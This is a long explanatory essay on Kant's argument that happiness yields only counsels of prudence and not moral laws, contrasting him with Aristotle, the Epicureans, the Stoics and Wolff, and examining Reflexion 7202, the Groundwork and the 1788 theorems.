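# Kant's separation of morality from self-interest and the question whether happiness is a merely empirical concept

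## The question and the ideas it rests on

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher whose ethics begins by separating what a person ought to do from what would make that person happy. He held that people can work out their duty by reason alone but can learn what will make them happy only from experience. He concluded that no principle of happiness or self-interest, however refined, can be the foundation of morality. Most European ethics before him had assumed that the ultimate reason to act well is to live well. Philosophers still disagree about whether he refuted that older view or misdescribed it.

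Kant wrote in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that "what duty is, is plain of itself to everyone", while a person's true and lasting advantage is "always veiled in impenetrable obscurity". Most people know well enough what they enjoy, but he meant advantage over the whole of one's existence. Someone who finds a wallet on a train knows at once that they should return it, though other moral questions can be agonizing. Nobody can say whether returning it will make them happier in thirty years.

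### A priori and empirical, hypothetical and categorical

A piece of knowledge is a priori if its justification does not rely on any particular experience, and empirical if it does. If Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Clara, then Anna is older than Clara. You need some experience to learn what "older" means, but once you know that, no survey of families could overturn the conclusion. Anna's knowledge that coffee after dinner keeps her awake is empirical, because she learned it by drinking the coffee and lying awake.

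For Kant, a priori knowledge is necessary and universal. Experience can show us that something has been true in every case so far, but not that it must be true. This is why he wanted morality to be a priori. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), quoted here in Early Modern Texts' modernized wording, he argues that a law must carry "absolute necessity" to oblige anyone, and that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans. A precept that rests on experience "may be called a practical rule but never a moral law". Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, explain that observing people can teach us what they do, or which conduct benefits them, but hardly what they must do whether they feel like it or not. They also note that Kant does not always seem to follow this method, since many of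 the specific duties he lists later appear to rely on general facts about human beings.

An imperative, for Kant, is a requirement that reason places on someone who could follow it but might not. A hypothetical imperative applies only to someone who has a certain end, as in "if you want to stay healthy, eat moderately." Johnson and Cureton point out that "want" is slightly loose here, because Kant means an end the person has committed to. Merely wanting a sandwich and not going out to get one isn't irrational. A categorical imperative, such as "do not make a promise you intend to break," applies whatever a person wants. He can't escape it by changing his wishes, as he could escape the advice about eating by ceasing to care about his health.

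Happiness is hard to fit into Kant's separation of morality from self-interest because he thought that all human beings will their own happiness by natural necessity. Nobody can escape "if you want to be happy, do this" by ceasing to want happiness. Prudence, or skill in choosing the means to one's own happiness, therefore seems nearly as inescapable as duty. Kant needed a further reason for saying that self-love "only advises" while the moral law "commands", and he looked for it in how we come to know what happiness requires.

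### What the word "happiness" covers

In ordinary English "happiness" often names a state of mind, such as pleasure, good mood or satisfaction with one's life. Call this the psychological sense. Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, whether or not that is a state of mind. Consider a retired man who is thoroughly pleased with his life, and whose oldest friend is quietly emptying his pension fund. For now he is happy in the psychological sense. Many people would still deny that things are going well for him. Others, who think that nothing counts in a life except how it feels, would say that he has lost nothing until he finds out. So the distinction leaves open whether the two ever come apart; it only keeps the questions separate. (Philosophers still argue over whether the everyday word is purely psychological.)

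Kant's best-known definition of happiness is psychological: a rational being's consciousness of "the agreeableness of life uninterruptibly accompanying his whole existence", in the translation quoted in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.3*. Hare, a contemporary philosopher, thinks the trouble starts with this definition, because Kant ties happiness to pleasure and pleasure to the satisfaction of inclinations (habitual desires that come from our sensory nature), and so makes happiness wholly empirical.

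A concept also differs from a conception. A concept fixes what we are asking about, and a conception is one particular answer. Aristotle gives the classic illustration in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says nearly everyone agrees that the highest good we can achieve is happiness, and that being happy is the same as living well and doing well, but they disagree about what happiness is. Some say pleasure, wealth or honour, and the same man will say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. These people share a concept but have different conceptions of it. Two people can therefore both say "happiness" while one reports on a mood and the other judges a whole life. Much of the dispute over Kant is about whether he and the Greeks used the word in these different ways.

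### Aristotle on living well

Aristotle's Greek word for happiness is *eudaimonia*, from *eu* (well) and *daimon* (a divinity or spirit). Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, notes that Aristotle makes no use of this etymology and treats the word as a mere substitute for "living well". To call someone *eudaimon* is to evaluate their life, not just to describe their state of mind.

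Aristotle sets two conditions for the highest good. It must be final, meaning that we always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else. Honour, pleasure and virtue don't meet this condition because, although we would choose them for themselves, we also choose them for the sake of happiness. The highest good must also be self-sufficient, so that by itself it makes a life "desirable and lacking in nothing", and by this he means the life of someone with parents, children, friends and fellow citizens. Happiness meets both conditions. But Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what it consists in, which he tries to do with the function argument of Book I, chapter 7.

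1. When a thing has a function or characteristic activity (*ergon*), its good lies in performing that activity well. This is true of a flute-player or a sculptor.
2. Human beings have such an activity. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do the eye, the hand and the foot; it would be odd if the human being as a whole had none.
3. The activity must be special to humans. Nutrition and growth we share with plants, and perception with horses and oxen. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
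4. A lyre-player and a good lyre-player have the same function. The good one performs it well.
5. People perform an action well when they perform it with the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, with the best and most complete.

He then adds "in a complete life", since one swallow does not make a summer and one good day does not make anyone happy.

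The most obvious objection to the second step is that nobody made human beings for a purpose. Lacewing, in *Aristotle's function argument*, weakens this objection somewhat by reading *ergon* as a thing's characteristic form of activity, closer to "functioning" than to "purpose". Aristotle also means more by reason than calculation, and the translator of *Book 1: Happiness as the Goal of Human Life* renders the Greek *logos* as "reason or speech". A harder problem is how to get from being a good specimen to having a good life. Playing beautifully makes someone a good lyre-player, but it does not obviously follow that playing beautifully is good *for* them. Some critics say the argument contains a fallacious inference, and Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, argues that the *Eudemian Ethics* reaches its conclusion without invoking a human function. Kraut asks why, even if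 living well means exercising some excellence, that excellence should be justice or temperance. He answers that Book I offers only an outline, and that Aristotle addresses people who already have decent habits and want to understand what is worthwhile in them.

On this account happiness is something one does. Aristotle points out that a person could have virtue and yet sleep through life or suffer terribly, and that nobody would call such a person happy except to defend a thesis. Happiness also depends partly on luck, because someone without friends, children, money or influence will have few chances to do anything fine, which limits their virtuous activity and therefore their happiness.

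It is hard to say whether Aristotle's account is a priori or empirical in Kant's sense. His claim that a thing's good lies in its characteristic activity reads like a point about concepts, but his claim that horses and humans share perception is ordinary biology. He also warned that conclusions in ethics hold only for the most part, and he thought young people were poor students of the subject because they lack experience of life. But he did not reach his answer by asking people what pleases them, and he rejected the most popular answer, pleasure, as a life fit for cattle.

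### Epicureans, Stoics and the eudaimonist tradition

Epicurus (341–270 BC) held that happiness is pleasure, understood as lasting freedom from pain and disturbance. A sensible person therefore rejects pleasures that bring greater pains later and accepts some pains for greater pleasures. He valued virtue as the reliable way to such a life. Kant respected Epicurus more than his theory, and remarked that his "constant cheerfulness of mind" required as much control of the inclinations as a strict moralist could ask.

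The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that virtue is enough for happiness. Aristotle believed that bereavement or poverty could damage a good person's happiness, but the Stoics thought that a good person who suffers these loses nothing that happiness requires.

Kant summed up the Epicurean and Stoic schools in one formula each. For the Epicurean, "To be conscious that one's maxims lead to happiness is virtue" (a maxim is the personal policy on which someone acts). For the Stoic, "To be conscious of one's virtue is happiness." In Kant's view, virtue and happiness are quite different things, and both schools had tried to make them one, differing only in which one they started from.

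These theories are usually called eudaimonism, the view that the agent's own happiness, or eudaimonia, is the ultimate ground of right action. *Kantian Eudaimonism* (2022) traces it from the ancients through the medieval Scholastics to the German rationalists of Kant's own century. Gåvertsson, in *Eudaimonism*, a short history of its reception, finds that Augustine accepted it outright and that Thomas Aquinas gave it its fullest Christian form. John Duns Scotus broke with it before Kant, around 1300. He gave the will two basic affections, one for the advantageous and one for justice, because he thought a will that could aim only at its own happiness would not be free. Gåvertsson counts Scotus and William of Ockham as the first in Western thought to really reject eudaimonism.

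### Wolff's chain from perfection to duty

The eudaimonism Kant knew best was German. Much of Germany learned philosophy from the textbooks of Christian Wolff (1679–1754). According to its title, his 1720 book on ethics treats human conduct with a view to promoting human happiness. His basic rule, as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian Wolff*, is to "do that which makes you and your state or that of another more perfect" and not to do whatever has the opposite effect.

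For Wolff, perfection is agreement among many parts. A clock is perfect when its parts work together to show the right time, and a life is perfect when all its actions serve one general purpose. Walschots reports two examples in *The Principle of Morality in Eighteenth-Century German Philosophy*. Eating and drinking too much is morally bad because it brings pain and dullness, which conflict with the natural state of the body. Doing mathematics is good because it exercises the soul's power to know.

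In a letter to Leibniz in 1715, Wolff explained how duty follows from this. When we perceive perfection we feel pleasure, and pleasure inclines the mind to act. Since he defined obligation as nothing more than the connection between a motive and an action, he concluded that we are obliged to pursue perfection, our own and other people's. He linked happiness to the highest good open to a human being, which he described as "an unhindered progress to ever greater perfections". None of this depends on God's commands, and Wolff said that actions would be good or evil even if there were no God.

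Wolff's opponent in Halle, the theologian Johann Joachim Lange, complained that the rule was egoistic, and Wolff does sometimes mention only the agent's own perfection. Walschots replies that Wolff more often speaks of perfecting the whole human race. Kant objected instead that applying the rule requires knowing what human bodies and minds are like and how actions affect them, much of which Wolff was content to learn from experience. Kant conceded that perfection is a concept of reason, and therefore grouped Wolff with the Stoics. But he argued that perfection in practice only means fitness for some end, and that without a prior moral law, that end comes from the wish to be happy.

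### Three claims that are easy to run together

Kant's position contains at least three claims.

1. People can learn only from experience what makes them happy.
2. People know their duty a priori.
3. Kant's a priori account of duty works only if happiness is a merely empirical matter.

One can accept the claims about happiness and duty and still deny the third claim, that one of them depends on the other. Readers often treat all three as one thought, and Kant's prose encourages this. The dependence claim is the one to test.

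There is a fair case that Kant's separation of morality from self-interest depends on happiness being a merely empirical concept. Kant drew up a table meant to list every possible rival to his own principle, from education and bodily feeling to perfection and the will of God. He rejected them all because, he argued, each ultimately rests on experience and so cannot give a necessary law. If someone could show by reasoning alone what happiness is for any rational being, this objection would not rule out a principle based on happiness, and Kant would need another.

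Kant's remarks on geometry are evidence against the claim that his separation of morality from self-interest depends on happiness being an empirical concept. Geometry contains practical rules, such as that to bisect a line you should draw equal circles centred on its two ends and join the points where they cross. We know a priori that this works, but the rule applies only to someone who wants to bisect a line. An instruction can therefore be both a priori and hypothetical, and perfect a priori knowledge of happiness might likewise yield only a very reliable instruction for anyone who wants to be happy. A defender of the dependence claim will answer that, on Kant's own account, wanting to be happy is not optional in the way that wanting to bisect a line is.

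The claim that happiness is a merely empirical concept could mean that only experience shows what happiness *is*, or that only experience shows what will bring it about. Aristotle could accept much of the second claim, since he thought that practical wisdom takes years of experience, and still say that the function argument had settled in outline what happiness is.

If the dependence claim is true, any philosopher who establishes a richer account of happiness by argument, without relying on experience of what pleases people, has damaged the foundation of Kant's ethics. If it is false, Kant could have accepted all of Aristotle's account of living well without changing his own account of duty.

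## Why Kant concluded by 1785 that happiness yields advice and not laws

In 1781 Kant defined happiness as the satisfaction of every desire. In a private note from around the same period, he tried out the idea that happiness has an a priori form. By the time he published the *Groundwork* in 1785, he was arguing that nobody can say what happiness consists in, and largely for this reason he treated prudence as a source of advice and kept the word "law" for morality.

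### The definition of 1781

Near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant wrote that happiness is the satisfaction of all our desires in variety, degree and duration. A woman who loves her work and her house, but whose brother refuses to speak to her, falls short in variety. If all her wishes come half true, she falls short in degree, and if they come fully true but only for a summer, she falls short in duration. Probably nobody has ever been happy by this standard, so it makes most sense as a limit that people try to approach.

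In matters of prudence, on this account, people use reason only to combine the ends their desires give them into one end, happiness, and to arrange the means to it. They have to learn from experience which desires they have and what will satisfy them. Someone thinking of moving to the coast cannot work out from the concept of a rational being whether she would enjoy the quiet or whether the damp would hurt her lungs. Kant held that we can know the moral law without knowing what we desire or what would satisfy us. The law concerns only the freedom of rational beings in general and the conditions under which that freedom can fit with a distribution of happiness according to principles.

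In 1781 Kant already wrote that the rule of prudence "advises" and the moral law "dictates", but he still called both laws. He was also clearer about how we know our duty than about why we do it. In the same chapter he claimed that without God and a future life, moral ideas would be objects of "approval and admiration, but not springs of purpose and action". Many commentators conclude that he had not yet reached his mature ethics, since he seems to need the hope of happiness to get people to act. Geismann (2021) rejects this view in *On the Alleged Pre-Critical Moral Philosophy in Kant's Critique of Pure Reason* and argues that Kant was not doing moral philosophy in that chapter at all.

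Kant also sketched there a "system of self-rewarding morality", a world in which everyone acts as they ought and free people thereby bring about their own and one another's lasting well-being. He called this only an idea, because it depends on everyone complying. Still, happiness in such a world would come from freedom and owe little to luck. He developed that thought further in private.

### Reflexion 7202

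Kant wrote notes to himself on loose sheets and in the margins of his textbooks, which the editors of his collected works numbered and printed as *Reflexionen*. Aramayo (2017) translated the four-page number 7202 into Spanish, with a commentary, in *A la búsqueda del sosiego interno*.

In this note Kant identifies happiness with the pleasure of knowing that one is content through one's own doing, not with the largest sum of enjoyments. He writes that happiness is thought and not felt. He is describing a kind of order. A person whose freedom had no rule could get what she wanted each time and still want things that conflict with her own will, as when she spends in March the money she is determined to have in April. Kant concludes that we must recognize a priori, as necessary, a law that restricts freedom to the conditions under which the will agrees with itself. He calls the result a well-ordered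 freedom.

Kant also uses a financial metaphor, trying out three German words for a basic stock of capital (*Hauptstuhl*, *Fonds*, *Grundstück*). The contentment that people get from their own agency is the capital, and whatever nature and luck add is a return on it. On this view, someone with a good income and good health but no such contentment would lack what allows the income and health to count toward happiness at all.

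This rests on an analogy with self-consciousness. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* Kant argued that a stream of colours and sounds amounts to experience of a world only if one and the same "I think" can accompany all of it. He called this unity apperception, and held that it cannot come from experience, because experience requires it. He drew the parallel himself in note 7204, which Aramayo sets beside 7202. Just as the identity of apperception is an a priori principle for combining all possible experience, the identity of my willing is the form that determines all self-satisfaction a priori. So satisfied desires must be unified to make a happy life, roughly as sensations must be unified to make experience.

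Scholars disagree about when Kant wrote 7202. Paul Schilpp put it at about 1775, and Aramayo gives 1775 to 1780. Paul Menzer placed it before the *Critique* of 1781, while Erich Adickes suggested the 1780s, based on the style, ink and paper. If 7202 is early, Kant tried the idea of an a priori happiness and moved on, but if it is late, he was still considering that idea at roughly the time he was telling his readers that every element of happiness comes from experience. Ink and paper are stronger evidence than a judgement about where an idea fits in Kant's development, but Adickes offered his date only as a suggestion.

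They also disagree about how to interpret notes like this one. Aramayo reads note 7202 as a sketch of a practical counterpart to apperception. He thinks Kant would have loved to make happiness the principle of ethics but could find no way to calculate it, and so settled for the one benefit that nobody can lose through bad luck. Kant does remark in the note that virtue has the privilege of drawing the greatest happiness from whatever nature offers. But he adds in the same sentence that the higher worth of virtue does not lie in its use as a means, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he recommended it because its benefit is secure.

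According to Frederick Rauscher's chapter in Pollok's collection *Knowledge, Freedom, and Taste* (2024), Paul Guyer finds an "original naturalistic ethics" in Kant's early notes and lectures. On this reading, human beings dislike being dominated and take satisfaction in the consciousness of their freedom, and they need rules of reason so that one free act does not ruin the chance of others. If note 7202 expresses the same view, then the agreement of the will with itself protects something people happen to value, and the supposedly a priori form rests on a fact of psychology. But in the note Kant asks for a law that we recognize as necessary. Rauscher's general objection also applies here, since even if every human being valued freedom, that would be a contingent fact.

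Four pages of notes are also too little to support a strong conclusion. Henry Allison, whom Rauscher cites, points out that Kant's notes contain many contrasting claims, so finding a claim in a few of them does not show that it was his considered view. Rauscher agrees, and values the notes as a record of ideas that Kant was working through. Number 7202 is good evidence that Kant could make sense of an a priori element in happiness, but not that he settled on it.

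In print, Kant kept the idea of a contentment that people owe only to their own conduct. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he writes that reason is capable of "a contentment after its own kind". In 1788 he named this self-contentment and described it as an analogue of happiness. *Kant on Moral Satisfaction* (Walschots 2017) explains that for Kant happiness is contentment with one's *condition*, whereas self-contentment is contentment with *oneself*. Self-contentment is only a partial relief from the discontent that inclinations always bring, and people feel it when they look back on having acted from respect for the law.

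Kant dropped the claim that this contentment is the first ingredient of happiness. In the note, inner order is a condition of being happy, whereas in the *Groundwork* a good will is the condition of being *worthy* of happiness. Kant evidently thinks that people without a good will can prosper, since he remarks that an impartial spectator takes no satisfaction in seeing this. Part of the change is verbal. Walschots cites lectures in which Kant connects *Glückseligkeit*, happiness, with *Glück*, luck, and so treats it as depending on conditions outside us. Once Kant had used the word for what depends on luck, he needed another name for what depends on ourselves. So when he writes in his published books that happiness is empirical, he means what is left after he has moved one a priori part of it elsewhere.

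### The argument of the *Groundwork*

Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into two kinds in 1785. Rules of skill apply to ends that a person may or may not have. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as rules of skill, because each set achieves its aim. Counsels of prudence apply to the one end that everybody has. In outline, his argument that these counsels cannot be commands goes like this:

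1. Every human being has happiness as an end, by natural necessity.
2. Whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs them, the indispensable means that are in their power. Kant calls this proposition analytic, meaning that it only unpacks what willing an end involves.
3. So if we could say definitely what happiness is, we could say what anyone who wants it must do.
4. But the idea of happiness demands an absolute whole, a maximum of well-being in one's present condition and in every future one.
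5. Everything that might go into that whole we know only from experience.
6. No finite being, however clever and powerful, can tell from experience what would make up the whole. That would take omniscience.
7. So we cannot act on definite principles in order to be happy. We can only follow counsels, such as diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which promote well-being on average.

Kant strengthened the opening step in the second edition of 1786. He had written that we can safely presuppose happiness as an end in every human being because it belongs to human nature. He now wrote that we can presuppose it "safely and a priori", and changed "nature" to "essence". So on his considered view, we know a priori that people want to be happy, and we learn from experience what would make them happy.

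Happiness is indefinite because we have to assemble elements that we know only from experience into a complete whole. The empirical origin of the elements would not make it indefinite alone, since the boiling point of water is also known from experience and is definite.

Kant considers four things that most people wish for and argues that none is certain to make them happy. Wealth may bring worry, envy and the schemes of other people. Knowledge may only show a person unavoidable evils that he does not yet see, or add new needs to desires that already trouble him enough. A long life might be a long misery. Health seems the safest wish, and Kant introduces it with "at least", but he points out that a weak body has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed.

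In these examples, wealth, long life and health fail to make people happy because of consequences that nobody foresaw. Knowledge can also fail by changing what a person wants. A man who has learned to tell good violin playing from mediocre, for example, can no longer enjoy the village orchestra. Kant had claimed earlier in the book that the more a cultivated person devotes reason to enjoying life, the further that person falls short of true contentment, and that many such people come to feel some hatred of reason and envy simpler people. Pinheiro Walla, in *Local Desire Satisfaction and Longterm Wellbeing* (2015), accordingly finds two sources of indeterminacy in Kant. We cannot foresee all the consequences of getting what we want, and we do not know our own desires with certainty.

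It makes a difference which of these carries the argument. A doctor who cannot promise a cure can still say which treatment has the best odds, so why couldn't prudence command us to do whatever has the best prospect of happiness on the evidence we have? In modern terms, a prudent person would score each action *a* by taking every outcome *o* it might have, multiplying the probability of that outcome by its value to her, and adding up the results:

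score(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* given *a*) × *h*(*o*)

Ignorance of consequences affects only *p*, and people can manage it, as insurers do, but ignorance of one's own desires affects *h*. If the woman thinking of the coast does not know how much quiet is worth to her against company, or whether living there would change her answer, she cannot work out from statistics about other people who moved whether she would be happy there. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), in a passage that Aramayo quotes, Kant wrote that even if nature obeyed our every wish, we could not settle on a fixed law for happiness, because we keep revising our idea of it.

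This answer to the doctor is limited, because people do know a good deal about *h*. Almost everyone knows they would rather not have toothache. Kant could grant this, since he allows that the counsels of prudence work on average and denies only that they command "in the strict sense". His conclusion is weaker than his talk of omniscience suggests. Prudent people have usable advice, but they cannot identify its exceptions in advance.

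### The contrast with duty

Kant thinks that duty is free of this trouble, and he illustrates the point with a false promise. Someone in difficulty wonders whether to make a promise he does not intend to keep. Whether this is prudent depends on whether losing other people's trust would later harm him more than the promise helps him now, and he may well get away with it. To find out whether it is right, he asks if he could will that everyone in difficulty make such promises. He sees that nobody would then believe a promise, so his own would be useless. Kant says he needs no "well-informed shrewdness" to work this out.

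The contrast is not quite so sharp, because the man relies on the fact that people stop trusting a practice once everyone abuses it, though anyone old enough to make a promise knows this. Aramayo goes further and finds a covert calculation of consequences in Kant's comment that people who did believe the liar would pay him back in the same coin.

In Reflexion 7202, Kant had asked why one should not lie but left the question open. An Epicurean would answer that lying damages one's happiness, but then a useful lie would be a legitimate exception. A Stoic would appeal to the heart's aversion to lying, but this will not persuade a man who enjoys deceiving people and never gets caught. A Platonist would call the lie detestable in itself, but Kant objected that a person would then not be free to do what he wants. The test of universal law gave him an answer that did not depend on the liar's prospects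 or feelings.

Kant sums up his case against happiness as a source of laws by calling it "an ideal not of reason but of imagination". For Kant, an ideal is an individual that fully matches some idea. His example of an ideal of reason is the Stoic sage, and anyone who understands what wisdom is can work out how the sage would behave. He compares the products of imagination to blurred sketches that people assemble from various experiences without being able to state the rule they followed. Someone imagining a happy life may picture a house, a face and a summer evening, but she cannot deduce from that picture what to do.

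### The man with gout

Kant's most vivid example of someone choosing under this uncertainty comes early in the *Groundwork*. A man with gout can choose to enjoy what he likes and put up with the pain. By his own reckoning he has at least not given up a present pleasure for the sake of a happiness that people say lies in health, and which may never come. Kant does not find this surprising. The man knows what the dinner offers and when he will have it, whereas happiness as a whole is only "a wavering idea", and to pursue it he would have to frustrate some of his inclinations for the sake of a total that he cannot add up. (This is awkward for the definition of 1781. If happiness is the satisfaction of *all* desires, nobody can reach it by a policy of leaving some of them unsatisfied.)

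Allen Wood, whose reading Pinheiro Walla rejects, thinks the man with gout is simply imprudent. He knows how to get brandy and how to keep his gout under control, but he puts a passing impulse before his satisfaction with his life as a whole. Wood thinks prudence has its own principle, beyond that of taking the means to one's ends. It requires people to form the most definite idea they can of their greatest attainable satisfaction, and to rank it above every other non-moral end.

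Pinheiro Walla answers that Kant never accuses the man of irrationality. If pleasure is what counts outside morality and the long-term pleasure is uncertain, it can be more rational to take the pleasure available now. On her reading, the man can still be criticized for violating a duty to himself, because Kant adds that even if the general wish for happiness does not move him, there remains a law that he should promote his own happiness from duty.

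Wood's reading has some support. Kant defines prudence, in its proper sense, as insight into how to unite all one's aims to one's own enduring advantage, and he says that a person who is merely clever at using others is "on the whole imprudent". But this definition makes the man with gout imprudent only if he has a workable idea of his enduring advantage, and Kant argues that he does not. Pinheiro Walla's reading fits the sentence better, because there Kant explains the man's choice without blaming him for it. Surprisingly, though, her reading implies that a man with gout can drink the brandy without any failure of prudence.

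How surprising this is depends on the man. Kant says that his hopes of health are "perhaps groundless", which is fair if he is eighty and has already given up brandy twice without any improvement. If he is forty and his attacks reliably follow his dinners, his hope of health is more than a guess, and on Kant's own account the advice to diet, which works on average, is good advice for him.

### A whole that nobody has experienced

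Kant says that all the *elements* of happiness come from experience, but he does not say this of the whole they must make up, and he could hardly do so. People have experienced good meals and good years, but nobody has experienced a maximum of well-being in every present and future condition. Kant himself holds that experience shows only what has been so up to now, so we cannot have got "absolute" and "every" from it. In the 1790 passage that Aramayo quotes, Kant says openly that human beings do not abstract the concept of happiness from their instincts. He describes it as a mere idea of a state, which they try to make their actual state match.

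An empiricist could reply that we get the idea of complete happiness by remembering good days and imagining them going on for ever, and Kant's phrase "ideal of imagination" gives this reply some support. But people always imagine some particular life, and they find each one wanting because they demand completeness. Kant's four cases rely on this demand. In each, he takes an attractive picture, such as a rich man or a long life, and asks what it leaves out.

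So even in 1785 happiness was not simply an empirical concept for Kant. People bring its form to experience and draw its content from experience. This is close to Reflexion 7202, except that the form now has nothing to do with morality.

Kant adds that if we had a determinate concept of happiness, imperatives of prudence would "entirely coincide with those of skill". They would be analytic, like the instruction for bisecting a line addressed to someone who wants to bisect it. Suppose an omniscient adviser gave Marta a complete list of what she must do to be happy. Since she wants to be happy and the list contains the only means, she could not rationally ignore it or treat it as a tip that works for most people. But its instructions would still be hypothetical imperatives, not categorical ones, because each would bind her only as a means to her happiness. Her neighbour's list would be different,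 since different people count different things toward their happiness.

This counts against the claim that Kant's account of duty depends on happiness being a merely empirical concept. Even if people knew exactly what their happiness required, the distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives would be the same.

The claim works better as an explanation of why prudence yields no *laws*. Shortly after the passage on happiness, Kant explains that only the categorical imperative deserves to be called a law, because we can always escape any other precept by giving up its aim. We can give up the aim of bisecting a line or poisoning someone, but nobody can give up the aim of happiness, and Marta has no doubt about what hers requires. Kant could point out that her list holds for her and not for her neighbour, but the rule "follow your own list" would hold for them both. To deny that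 this rule is a law, he needed a reason that did not depend on anyone's ignorance, and in 1788 he tried to give one.

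## The argument of 1788 that every principle of happiness is empirical

Kant argued in 1788 that even a complete and certain list of what will make a person happy would not give her a law to follow. He gave his reasons in the opening chapter of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, which he laid out like a geometry textbook, with a definition, four theorems and long remarks.

A practical principle, as Kant defines it, is a general policy for the will that has more particular rules under it. It is a maxim if the person who holds it regards it as valid only for their own will, and a law if it holds for every rational being. A man who has resolved to avenge every insult, for example, can see that his resolution is only a maxim. Even good advice can fall short of a law. Kant's example is the advice to work hard and save while young, so as not to be poor in old age. This doesn't apply to a young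 man who expects money from elsewhere, doesn't expect to grow old, or thinks he could manage on very little. A law has to determine what he should will regardless of what he wants or is able to achieve. If "Never make a deceitful promise" is a valid rule, it is a law.

### Theorem I: a desired object gives no law

In Theorem I, Kant considers principles that people adopt because they want something. He calls what they want the "matter" of the principle, and it can be anything from a meal to peace in Europe.

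1. Suppose a woman adopts a principle because she wants some object, so that the desire comes before the principle.
2. What moves her to choose is then her idea of the object, together with a relation between that idea and herself that makes her want to bring the object about.
3. This relation is pleasure in the object's existing.
4. Nobody can know a priori whether a given idea will bring pleasure, pain or neither.
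5. So her principle is empirical, because it depends on something that only experience can teach her.
6. Moreover, rational beings are not all susceptible to the same pleasures in the same degree.
7. A law must have an objective necessity that we can recognize a priori.
8. So her principle can serve as her maxim but cannot be a law, even for her.

The phrase "even for her" rules out private laws. Kant denies that "go sailing whenever you can" is a law even for a woman who loves sailing, because it would stop applying to her if she stopped enjoying it, and losing that enjoyment would not be a mistake.

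Theorem I applies only to principles adopted because of a prior desire for some object. Kant says that every volition must have an object, so he accepts that moral people want things. A woman who repays a loan, for example, wants the lender to have the money. The theorem applies to her only if she adopted the rule of repaying because she already liked the thought of the lender being paid.

Kant gives no argument for the claim that we cannot know a priori what will please us, though it is obviously true of foods such as oysters. Later in the same book he allows one exception, perhaps the only one, which is that we can know a priori that the moral law must cause us a kind of pain, because it thwarts our inclinations. This exception does not give happiness a law, since the pain comes from the moral law and so cannot be its basis. But it means that Kant did not think that every link between an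 idea and a feeling can be known only from experience.

### Theorem II: one kind of motive

Kant next claims that all principles resting on a desired object are of a single kind, however different the objects.

1. Pleasure in an object depends on the object's being there and on how it affects the person. It therefore belongs to feeling and not to the understanding.
2. So an object that people desire before they have any principle moves them through the agreeableness they expect from it.
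3. Happiness is agreeableness that accompanies a person's whole existence without interruption.
4. Self-love is the principle of making happiness, so defined, the highest ground of choice.
5. So every principle that rests on a desired object belongs to self-love.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the man with gout who chooses the brandy acts for an agreeableness he expects but has given up on the lifelong total. Reath, in *Formal principles and the form of a law*, closes much of this gap by reading the principle of happiness as a general pattern of choice, in which the satisfaction one expects from an action is a reason to do it. People can follow that pattern without any plan for their lives as a whole. The satisfaction need not be selfish either, since someone who enjoys making others happy also follows the pattern, and Reath therefore finds "self-love" a somewhat misleading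 name.

According to Vazquez (2025), in *Kant's Rejection of Stoic Eudaimonism*, Theorem II puts perfectionists, Stoics and believers in divine command in the same class as Epicurus, and would also put a theory that demanded radical altruism there. Vazquez reports that most scholars attribute this reductive view of non-moral motives to Kant, though they still dispute whether it amounts to hedonism.

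In Remark I, Kant defends the reduction. Other philosophers had distinguished higher desires from lower ones by whether the idea of the object came from the understanding or the senses. Kant replies that where an idea comes from makes no difference if it can move someone only by promising pleasure. A person who needs money to spend does not care whether the gold came from a mine or a river. Similarly, someone who cares only about enjoyment asks "how great, how long continued, how easily obtained, and how often repeated" a pleasure is.

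Kant admits that some pleasures are more refined. People enjoy overcoming obstacles and developing their talents, and these pleasures are more in our power than others and do not wear out. But he thinks that anyone who concludes that they move the will in a different way is like an amateur metaphysician who imagines matter so fine that it turns into spirit. He praises Epicurus for consistency, because Epicurus probably traced many pleasures to the higher powers of the mind and still held that they were the same kind of pleasure as the coarsest.

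Kant's evidence is that people trade these things against one another. The same man may return unread an instructive book that he cannot get again, to avoid missing a hunt. He may leave a fine speech early to be in time for dinner, or turn away a poor man he would normally be glad to help, because he has only enough money for the theatre. Kant argues that the man could not compare the strength of these motives if they differed in kind.

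These examples show that people choose between very different things, but not that they do it by measuring one common quantity. A father who leaves a concert at the interval because he promised to read to his daughter need not have estimated how much agreeableness each would bring him. Kant's own moral psychology also includes motives that compete without a common measure. In the same chapter he imagines a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. Here duty competes with the love of life, and Kant would not say that the man compares them by how much pleasure they offer. Kant can reply that duty prevails by authority and not by strength. But once he allows one motive to compete with pleasure without being a pleasure, he cannot infer that all other motives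 are pleasures just because they compete.

### Agreement about what pleases

In Remark II Kant comes close to Marta's case. He grants that "to be happy is necessarily the wish of every finite rational being", because beings with needs do not start out satisfied with their whole existence. But he calls happiness "only a general name" for whatever people's feelings of pleasure and pain lead them to pursue. The name does not determine what anyone should do, and the things it covers differ between people and change over a person's life.

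This is Kant's answer to the suggestion that "follow your own list" is a law of happiness that holds for everyone. Korsgaard (2024) clarifies the answer in *How We Can Be Free*. Particular hypothetical imperatives, such as "you ought to exercise", apply only to people who have a certain end, but the general principle that we should take the means to our ends applies to every rational being without condition. On her account this principle is not hypothetical, although it requires no particular action until someone supplies an end. "Follow your own list" seems to be the same sort of principle. Kant could accept that it binds everyone and still deny that anything on Marta's list is a law for her, because each item is there only because of what she wants.

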